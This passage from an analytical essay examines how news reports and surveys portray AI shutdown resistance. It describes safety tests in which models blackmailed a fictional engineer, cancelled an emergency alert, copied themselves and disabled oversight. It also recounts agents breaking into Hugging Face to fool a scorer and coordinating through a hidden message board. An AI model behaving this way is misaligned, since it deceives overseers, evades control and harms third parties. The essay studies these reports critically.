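His two explanations lead to different predictions about Apollo's test. A model that wanted to survive as people do would have a reason to copy itself whatever its replacement was for. If survival was only a subgoal, the model had a reason to copy itself because the replacement would abandon renewable energy, and a successor with the same goal might have served that goal just as well. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by changing the email's sentence about the company's plans.

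Audiences aren't always told that survival is a subgoal. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) quotes Hinton telling a Shanghai conference that same July that AI agents will want first to survive and second to achieve the goals people assign. In the argument he gave Quanta, an AI seeks to survive because that helps it achieve its assigned goal. Someone who remembers the Shanghai list, with survival first, could easily mistake survival for a separate wish.

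### Blackmail and the trapped manager

Retellings have changed Anthropic's blackmail test in similar ways. Digi24's *„Nașul AI” a dezvăluit singura soluție pentru ca omenirea să poată supraviețui*, a Romanian article about Hinton, describes the setting fairly. Claude Opus 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that the company was about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The article quotes Anthropic's statement that in these scenarios the model will often try to blackmail the engineer. But the subheading reads, in translation, that artificial intelligence tries to blackmail people if it feels threatened. It generalizes from one model in a fictional scenario to all AI, drops the word "often", and adds the claim that AI can feel threatened.

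In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies in such scenarios. Vávra (2025) reported the results in *Vědci v panice* ("Scientists in a panic") for the Czech site Tiscali.cz, under a headline saying that AI had for the first time chosen a human's death over being switched off. He opens by crediting AI with instincts, ambitions and a desire to survive. Further down, he explains that the dying man was a fictional manager in a server room full of toxic air, that the models could cancel an automatic alert to the emergency services, and that most of them did. He also reports Anthropic's caution that these were extreme hypothetical situations.

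His article contains evidence against its opening line. He writes that the researchers threatened some models with replacement and told others to act against their original goals. Some models also passed confidential information to a "competitor" that claimed to share their goals. Leaking the information would not keep a model running, but it could advance the model's goal if the competitor really shared it. A desire to survive therefore explains only part of what he describes.

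Neither article reports how often each model misbehaved in Anthropic's tests. Digi24 does give a rate for an OpenAI model, which tried to disable its oversight in 5% of cases when it concluded that it would be shut down. The figure appears to come from the Apollo tests, although Digi24 doesn't mention the strongly worded goal. If each trial is independent, a model with a 5% rate has a 99.4% chance of doing this at least once in a hundred trials. The statement "The AI disabled its oversight" would then almost certainly be true, but without the rate, readers couldn't tell whether the model did so occasionally or every time.

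Even a low rate can be a concern, since companies run popular models millions of times. But multiplying 5% by the number of ordinary conversations wouldn't show how often the behavior happens, because few of those conversations resemble the test, so a retelling needs to give both the rate and the setting in which the researchers measured it.

Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* reports that models ignored shutdown prompts in Palisade's test, resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's and tried to avoid replacement in Apollo's. It sensibly warns readers against thinking of this as a biological drive, and suggests that the models were probably reproducing patterns from their training data and following instructions badly. But it leaves out the tasks that the models were trying to finish, so it can't explain that they may have resisted because being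 switched off or replaced would have stopped them from finishing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in began during a test, but Hugging Face's systems were real and were not part of the test. The record is unusually detailed. OpenAI published a technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a separate report by three outside investigators from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

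OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a system that OpenAI had provided for downloading software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

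The agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer, rather than to steal the answers, which would be the obvious motive. Wijk and colleagues found that they had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the board. But from reading the ExploitGym paper, the agents had inferred that a scorer would inspect their transcripts and fail anyone who obtained a flag in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so they could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

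The investigators used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
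| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main reason for around 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for roughly 30. Staying switched on isn't on the list of reasons. These numbers are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the classifying, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it lied.

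The way the agents treated their own runs is better evidence against a survival instinct. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks, and several crashed or ended their runs while collecting information for the others. One agent told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent with a large computing budget left hesitated at first. It assumed that the scorer would fail it anyway, so it reasoned that its prospects were perhaps already close to nothing and that giving up the run was rational.

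In the off-switch calculation, an agent with almost no chance of success gains almost nothing by staying on, and this agent reasoned in much the same way. The calculation doesn't explain why it would help the others, because their success added nothing to its own score. Training may be part of the reason, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

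The incident does support another part of Bostrom's thesis. Agents working on many different programs sought login details, infrastructure and information about the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that many had only a vague hope that the attack would turn up something useful. This counts as power-seeking in the modest sense. But the convergence is narrower than the kind Bostrom described, because all these agents were trying to pass the same test.

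The pattern also appeared without a hacking assignment. OpenAI reports that in May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access, so it tried to compromise the software-download system to get online.

### How the press explained the motive

Much of the coverage mentioned that the agents were pursuing an assigned goal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the incident as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign them. Nolan's article for Fortune used "went rogue" in its headline, but its text explained that the models were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* mentioned the goal in its headline, which ended by saying that the agents did whatever it took to achieve it.

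The word "rogue" caused some confusion because it can describe either what a system does or why it does it. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected the word because the agent had done what people asked, though it cheated along the way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepted it for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, as long as it wasn't taken to mean that the model had developed malicious goals. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Both men thought the agent was pursuing its assignment. Digital Trends' headline, *OpenAI’s powerful AI agents ran amok and hacked multiple services*, continued with "on their own" and didn't mention the assignment, although the line below it mentioned a raid for answers.

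Early reports got the motive partly wrong, but only because they followed OpenAI's account. *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, published by iTnews, describes how that account changed. In July, OpenAI said the models had gone after the test's solutions. By late August, the explanation was that they wanted to hide their cheating from a check that would never happen. Either way, the break-in was a means to a better score. The word "paranoid" in the headline suggests fear, but the agents had drawn a wrong conclusion from a research paper.

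The August reports also described the agents in more human terms. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said that the agents had a "boss" and "sacrificed their own". Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, wrote about secret civilisations and a conspiracy, but he also explained that OpenAI had trained the model to be highly persistent and had accidentally given it impossible tasks. Homeland Security News Wire headlined its report *Artificial Altruism*, referring to the agents' help for one another.

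Some of the language in news reports came from the agents themselves, which wrote about peers and sacrifice, and from Wijk and colleagues, who called some of the behaviour altruistic. But the agents' choice of words is poor evidence of feeling. Hinton said their cries of "Oh my God" were only imitations of words that people use, according to the Bengali-language outlet Ajker Patrika, which reported on his interview with The Guardian. The word "sacrifice" calls for the same caution, although some runs did end early.

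Reassuring versions can also be wrong. *Godfather of AI*, a CNN report (Egan, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel as saying that the agents were amoral and "didn't know they're cheating". The transcripts contradict the second claim, since many agents wrote that the attack was outside the task they had permission to do. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same, while another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Goertzel may still be right that most of them were amoral.

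### Are these stories marketing?

Quanta's essayist suspects that companies tell frightening stories because such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". She notes that companies publish system cards voluntarily, and a model that can outwit a human sounds impressive. Her explanation fits the CAPTCHA story reasonably well, since the details OpenAI left out would have made GPT-4 look less capable, though we don't know that OpenAI left them out for that reason. It fits the Alignment Research Center less well, because the Center published the log that made the debunking possible and wrote that the excerpt had attracted more attention than it expected.

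Hinton sees the opposite incentive, telling Egan that companies investing in AI have an interest in saying that it won't go rogue. OpenAI's response to the break-in partly supports him. In its report, the company stresses that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype not meant for release, that safeguards were switched off and that customer data was unaffected. Defense One (2026) also quotes the company's claim that its production setup can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A company that sells AI wants its models to look both powerful and safe, so its account could be slanted either way.

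OpenAI also didn't control when this story came out. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility for it. Even if the story made OpenAI's models look impressive, the intrusion did real damage. By OpenAI's own account, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Egan reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. We can't tell from these incidents how often models behave this way in everyday use. The Hugging Face agents, for example, were running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, although nobody had set up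 Hugging Face as a target.

Quanta published its essay before the break-in. Its author became convinced that people needn't worry about an AI deceiving or killing them because it wants to stay alive, unless someone instructs it to. The break-in doesn't contradict the author's view about a will to live. But it shows that agents can deceive and attack without being told to, since the instructions for ExploitGym allowed them to use only the intended flaw.

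Freedman's *How OpenAI's rogue AI agents tried to trick a robot detector* describes a September report by a startup, which found that the OpenAI system had tried to use another AI model to get past a robot detector while repeatedly trying to break into a company's computers. Nobody had assigned this attack, whereas in the GPT-4 test researchers had told the model to hire a human and reminded it to ask the worker for help.

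## What surveys show the public and AI researchers believe

Surveys could measure how many people misunderstand why a machine might resist being switched off, which we can't learn from misleading news stories. They could ask people to explain the argument or apply it to a new case, but most instead ask whether people have heard of an idea, whether they agree with a conclusion, or how worried they are. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. A researcher may expect machines to resist shutdown without having heard the term "instrumental convergence", or may know the argument and still reject it, as Yann LeCun did in the 2019 debate.

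### What AI experts think about off-switches

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts whether they knew the term "instrumental convergence" and whether they held beliefs connected with it. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

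Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of them bear on shutdown.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
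| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

About half of the experts expected self-preservation drives, but they don't necessarily accept instrumental convergence. The full wording was that the drives would "spontaneously emerge", which sounds more like a survival instinct than a step in a plan. Someone who thinks machines will develop a will to live would agree, while someone who follows the coffee robot argument might agree too, or might disagree because the robot has no such drive and doesn't need one. The off-switch statement is also ambiguous. A respondent could reject it because a hospital can't do without its software, without considering that the software might resist.

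The groups disagreed much more about the off switch than about self-preservation. Safety researchers rated the off-switch statement at least 1.4 points lower than the other two groups did, but rated the self-preservation statement only about 0.4 points higher. Academics and engineers seem to expect nearly as much self-preservation as safety researchers do, but to be more confident that people can deal with it. The comparison is shaky, though, because the safety group probably had only seven people. Every average for that group is a multiple of one-seventh.

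Field sorts the answers into two outlooks. Experts who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can just turn them off, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Experts who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect self-preservation drives and to want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that people can just turn AI off at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built.

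These outlooks come from correlations between answers, which would also appear if most experts held views in between, so the survey doesn't establish that the field has split into two camps. It does identify a real disagreement, because instrumental convergence applies only to agents. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool can accept every step of the argument and still think it irrelevant. One respondent wrote that current language models are "non-agential" and have no motivations or objectives of their own. That person was disputing whether the argument's main condition, agency, is met, which requires some understanding of the condition.

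### The 21% figure

Field writes in the paper's abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and makes a similar claim in the discussion section. But in the detailed results, 21% is the share who said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% more knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. The remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. The published table merges those two answers, so it doesn't show exactly how many experts had heard of the idea.

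An incorrect version of this finding has spread. In a June 2026 script, The Right Questions (2026) contrasts the 21% who "had even heard" of the idea with the 78% who thought researchers should worry about catastrophe, and presents the mismatch as alarming. In fact, about one expert in five knew the idea well, and nearly two in three knew at most its name.

That is still a low level of familiarity, but specialists often don't know each other's vocabulary. In the same survey, 43% had no more than heard of empirical risk minimisation, the standard principle of choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data. Respondents also rated their own familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence", so an expert who knew the idea from Russell's coffee robot but didn't know Bostrom's name for it would have counted as unfamiliar. If the same people answered both questions, at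 least 14% of them expected self-preservation drives although they had at most heard of the term.

### Whether doubt comes from not knowing the argument

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, because people who knew AI safety terms were more concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those who knew that term well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

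These differences are small. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. About 23 respondents knew the term well, so the gap between 29% and 41% amounts to two or three people.

The gap was larger for scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Only 15% of respondents who knew the term well (about four of 26) thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Part of this gap may reflect people's jobs. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with the statement, because their average was too low. If all seven knew the term well, then about four of the other 19 who knew it agreed, or 21%. That is still below 41%, but with groups this small the difference could be partly due to chance.

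Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether unfamiliarity with safety terms causes doubt about AI risk or results from it. Researchers who already worry about AI have a reason to read the safety literature and will pick up its vocabulary there, while those who think AGI is centuries away have no such reason and will stay unfamiliar with the terms. The way the sample was recruited could also produce a correlation. Field recruited many of the safety researchers through a safety fellowship, and experts who know the argument and find it silly may have been less willing to take the survey.

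Field's reading test gives stronger evidence about cause and effect. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts, then rated the nine statements again. The texts were an excerpt from Stuart Russell on why people fear misaligned AI, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a Wired article that mentions neither AGI nor human extinction. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, readers of the first three texts should have become more concerned than readers of the Wired article.

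Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to establish that any text had an effect. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four. Field takes the small shifts as support for the view that experts hold stable and distinct worldviews, but the test was too small to support that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. A simple comparison of final ratings between two groups of that size would often miss a difference of less than a full point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's ratings before and after reading helps, but it could still miss a modest effect.

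The test also didn't measure comprehension. A participant who didn't change their mind might have understood Russell and disagreed, or skimmed the passage and missed the point. To find out whether ignorance causes doubt, researchers would have to explain the argument to a random half of a large group, check that those people could apply it, and compare what the two halves believe.

### What researchers said when someone explained it

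An older set of interviews is better evidence of informed disagreement, because the interviewer presented the argument before asking researchers what they thought of it. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Field later drew the survey's nine statements from objections raised in 42 of these interviews.

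Gates asked about "instrumental incentives", the same argument under another name. In one version of the question, an AI runs a company and notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs human approval, so it gives its overseers a one-page memo that leaves out some information. Gates pointed out that nobody had given the AI a survival function, then asked the researchers whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and whether this was dangerous.

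Of the 91 who gave some response, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 51 called it invalid at some point, so at least 15 did both in the same conversation. The two most common reasons for rejecting it were that designers wouldn't give a system an objective that produced such incentives, and that humans or other AI systems would oversee it. LeCun had made both points in 2019. Someone could give either reason and still accept that an agent with an unfinished task has a reason to stay on, because both are reasons to doubt that people will build such an agent carelessly or leave it unsupervised.

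So some researchers do reject the argument after hearing it, for reasons that address it. The interviews also partly fit Field's suggestion, since researchers who had already heard of AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend, accepted the argument more often. Again, knowledge may persuade people, or people who find such arguments plausible may seek them out. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but there was no comparison group, and the figure doesn't show which way their beliefs had moved.

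The exact numbers deserve little weight. Gates didn't ask everyone every question, and one person sorted most of the answers without a thorough second check. The question also combined two claims. A researcher who thought the incentive was real but easy to manage would have had to choose between calling the argument valid or invalid, which may explain why some of the people surveyed called it both.

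### What AI researchers worry about most

A much larger survey suggests that loss of control is a minority concern. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to the survey, and analysed 4,260 complete responses from 92 countries (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk, such as a rogue AI taking over or human extinction. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

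Karanam, who did most of the sorting, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. Those worries appeared in 4.0% of the answers, and a fear that AI would disempower people appeared in 1.0%. One answer could fall under up to three headings, so the combined share for all three concerns is between 4.0% and 8.4%. This is still small, but it could be more than twice the 3% figure.

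A question about someone's greatest worry measures their priorities. A researcher might be sure that capable agents will resist shutdown and still worry more about misinformation, such as fake videos in the next election. The result is therefore compatible with Field's finding that 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

After an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers, headlines reported that researchers thought there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. That 5% is an estimate of probability and doesn't contradict the 3%, which is a share of people. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well name something else as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such estimates at all, because it treats researchers as forecasters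 with special access to the future and hides their uncertainty.

Their own survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, earlier than the publication date suggests. That was before Palisade's shutdown tests and two years before the Hugging Face break-in, so researchers might answer differently now. Some of the answers show how respondents understood the worry about control. One person who feared malicious use explicitly set aside the idea of a rogue superintelligence, comparing it to HAL 9000 and to Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films. A researcher who knows the idea mainly from films could dismiss it without having met the argument from goals.

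### How the public pictures AI

People outside the field seldom have an opinion on instrumental convergence, but they do have a picture of AI, and it affects which explanations seem natural to them. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into twenty types.

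Respondents most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (about 10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Tools, search engines, computers and libraries together made up about 31% of the answers, and assistants, children, teachers and friends made up about 17%. Only 2% compared AI to a plant, an ecosystem or some other living thing that might grow beyond human control.

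Neither of the larger groups of metaphors fits the argument from goals very well. People who think of AI as a calculator will find shutdown resistance absurd, because a calculator has no reason to stay on. Thinking of AI as a friend suggests the wrong reason for resistance, because we assume that friends want to live. Everyday life offers few examples of the agent in the argument, which compares plans but has no feelings.

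During the study, people's metaphors for AI scored 34% higher on human-likeness and 41% higher on warmth, but 8% lower on competence. The researchers measured human-likeness by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". This measures how people talk about AI, and someone who calls it a wise old friend may not believe that it has feelings. Participants were also describing how AI works in general and had been told that accuracy didn't matter, so their metaphors are only indirect evidence of how they would expect an AI to react to being switched off.

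Experiments give firmer evidence of what people infer. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 2,702 people read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the first, some participants read that Corion acts independently, chooses its own goals and can turn itself on at any time, while others read that it can do none of this. Neither description mentioned feelings, yet people who read about the independent Corion rated its capacity to feel pain and have other sensations about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale.

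People also inferred autonomy from feeling, and did so more strongly. In the second experiment, people who read that Corion has sensations and moods rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read that it has none. Readers evidently assume that independence and feeling go together. A story about an AI that protected its off-switch may therefore lead people to think the AI has feelings, even if the writer never uses a word like "fear". Nobody in these experiments read about shutdown resistance, so this is an extrapolation, but a modest one.

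Across the four experiments, describing Corion as autonomous increased people's sense that AI is a threat more than describing it as sentient did. The effects were small, about half a point on a seven-point scale in each of the first two experiments, but they suggest that people can take a machine seriously as a danger without believing that it suffers or hates.

Two details of the design could have exaggerated the link between independence and feeling. The descriptions called Corion "they" and "themselves", which may have made it seem like a person. Participants in the first two experiments also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, which invites sympathy. Corion also has more autonomy than the argument from goals requires. It can choose to read about the wind instead of doing its calculations, whereas the coffee robot never chooses its own goal.

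### What opinion polls measure

National polls show that many Americans are worried about AI, but their worry is weak evidence of what they understand. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a representative sample of 1,330 adults what AI will do to the country over the next decade. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about its effect on people's daily lives. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, reports a poll on policy in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, also a campaigning group, polled 2,000 adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and tested their knowledge as well.

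| Poll | When | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 42% expect a negative effect on the US, 17% a positive one | General worry |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026 | 55% expect more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% more good | General worry |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Voters want the most powerful AI built only if people can shut it down | Policy preference |
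| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 66% call the prospect of uncontrollable AI a good reason not to build superhuman systems | Worry about loss of control |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | Fewer than half correctly judged whether AI can act to prevent its own shutdown | Factual knowledge |

The June 2026 result on shutdown shows that people want an off-switch, which doesn't mean they expect a machine to resist it. Voters might also want the switch in case criminals misuse a system or a company refuses to withdraw a faulty one.

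When people name their own reasons for concern, they often mention more immediate problems. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about jobs. At most 26% were most concerned about anything else, including loss of control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that much of the backlash against AI had centred on jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Then an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, and members of Congress from both parties responded.

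Most of these polls predate that resignation and the break-in at Hugging Face. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes an online survey of American adults that overlapped with the break-in. It ran from 5 July to 1 August 2026, so it could have captured the first reactions but not the response to the detailed reports in late August. The survey covered how people use AI, how far they trust it and where they think it belongs. People could share the title's preference for keeping humans in charge whatever they believe about why a machine might resist.

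The Future of Life Institute's knowledge test comes closest to measuring comprehension. Participants judged whether AI could already do various things, might do them later, or never would. Many knew that AI can't experience genuine emotions. Just under half answered correctly about its ability to deceive people, and even fewer did about its ability to resist its own shutdown. The results are consistent with people reasoning that a machine without feelings has no motive to resist. But the published results don't show whether the same people gave both answers, and there could be other explanations, such as people not having heard about tests of these abilities.

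People who scored higher on the test were more worried. Among the top scorers, 77% considered uncontrollable AI a good reason not to build superhuman systems, compared with 52% of the lowest scorers. The test itself partly produces this result, so it doesn't establish that knowledge leads to concern. Someone who follows alarming news about AI will know that models have deceived people and resisted shutdown, and will score points for that.

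Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%, compared with 39% of those with low test scores. People's ratings of their own knowledge can evidently differ from their test results, which is another reason for caution about Field's survey, where experts rated their own familiarity.

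Even the shutdown question in this test measures whether people know a fact, not whether they know the reason for it. Someone who thinks chatbots are terrified of dying would get it right. A test of comprehension could describe a robot on a harmless errand and ask why it might block its off-switch. The possible answers could include fear, hatred, a built-in survival rule and the unfinished errand. The test could then ask whether the robot would still block the switch once the errand was done. Someone who understood the argument could answer both questions correctly and still think that no company will ever build such a robot.

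## What experiments show about changing people's views

Unlike an opinion poll, an experiment can show whether a text or a talk changes what people believe. Researchers and campaigners have run several on AI risk since late 2022, and people usually came away more worried. People can be persuaded without understanding the argument, since a reader can become more worried while still thinking that a machine would guard its off-switch out of fear.

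### Human-sounding language

Critics often warn that phrases like "the model thinks" mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with US adults who had no background in computer science. Each person read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles and answered questions about AI before and after. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products.

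The researchers prepared two versions of these articles and assigned people to them at random. They generally made a text less human-sounding by replacing verbs that we associate with people and by describing AI as a tool that somebody uses. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815.

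The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the results would be if the text had an effect than if it had none, or the reverse. They treated values below 3 as inconclusive. With both technologies combined, the results for 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no difference between the human-sounding and neutral versions. One of the 12 was belief that people may lose control of AI, for which the results were about seven times more probable if the wording made no difference. The results were inconclusive only on whether AI will match human teachers.

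The finding is less firm for language models alone, for which the figure for loss of control was 1.9. The calculation also assumes that any effect would typically be about half a point on a five-point scale, so it is better at ruling out effects of that size than at ruling out smaller ones. Hou and colleagues add that small effects could build up over years of exposure.

For shutdown resistance, the choice of articles is a bigger limitation. They explained how chatbots and recommendation systems work, so the experiment didn't compare "the AI fought for its life" with "the program disabled the switch to finish its task". The two versions also had the same content. In the experiments with the imaginary assistant Corion, by contrast, the researchers changed what the assistant could do, and people's beliefs about its feelings changed a great deal. Retellings of safety tests often change both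 the wording and the content, by adding a wish to live and leaving out the assigned goal. Together, the two studies suggest that leaving out the goal may mislead people more than a careless verb does, though neither tested this directly.

The US National Science Foundation and South Korea's science ministry supported the work.

### What the articles about danger changed

The group that read about the dangers of AI did change its views. Its rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale (Bayes factor 147,324), and its confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 (Bayes factor 37). The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which seems odd after several pages about rogue AI, but the average scores may explain it.

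| Articles | Agreement that people may lose control, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-sounding | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, neutral | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-sounding | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Dangers of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 |

Agreement fell in every group because the questions changed. Beforehand, people rated easily accepted statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards, they rated ones that are harder to accept, such as that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Hou and colleagues tested the danger articles by comparing the same readers' scores before and after, so the change of questions could have hidden a real effect.

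Comparing the groups with one another is fairer, since they all answered the same questions. Agreement fell by an average of about half a point in the other four groups but by only 0.14 among people who had read about danger. The articles about danger therefore probably made people more concerned about losing control than they would otherwise have been, although the published analysis doesn't test this difference. The comparison between human-sounding and neutral wording doesn't have the same problem, because it was already between groups. The result for AI's effect on society is also secure, since that question stayed the same.

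People also described a chatbot conversation in more human terms after reading about danger. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own standard unless they meant 2,671.

### An evening at Harvard

A live event gives people more time with an argument and a chance to question it. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spent about 13 minutes summarising the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

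For the main question, people estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| How much people said they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
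|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

One other person had known nothing about the subject. We would expect this pattern if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. Existing opinions don't explain it, since the groups started with similar estimates. But the "60% of newcomers" who moved up were only nine people, and two experts moving down are too few to establish a trend. People also rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might have remembered knowing less than they did.

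The audience was unusual, too, because they had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the risk at about 50% before anyone spoke. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average answer of 16.2% to a similar question that didn't include the condition about companies being unimpeded. Another 40 people at Harvard completed only the pre-talk survey. If they left because the talk didn't convince them, the figures overstate its effect.

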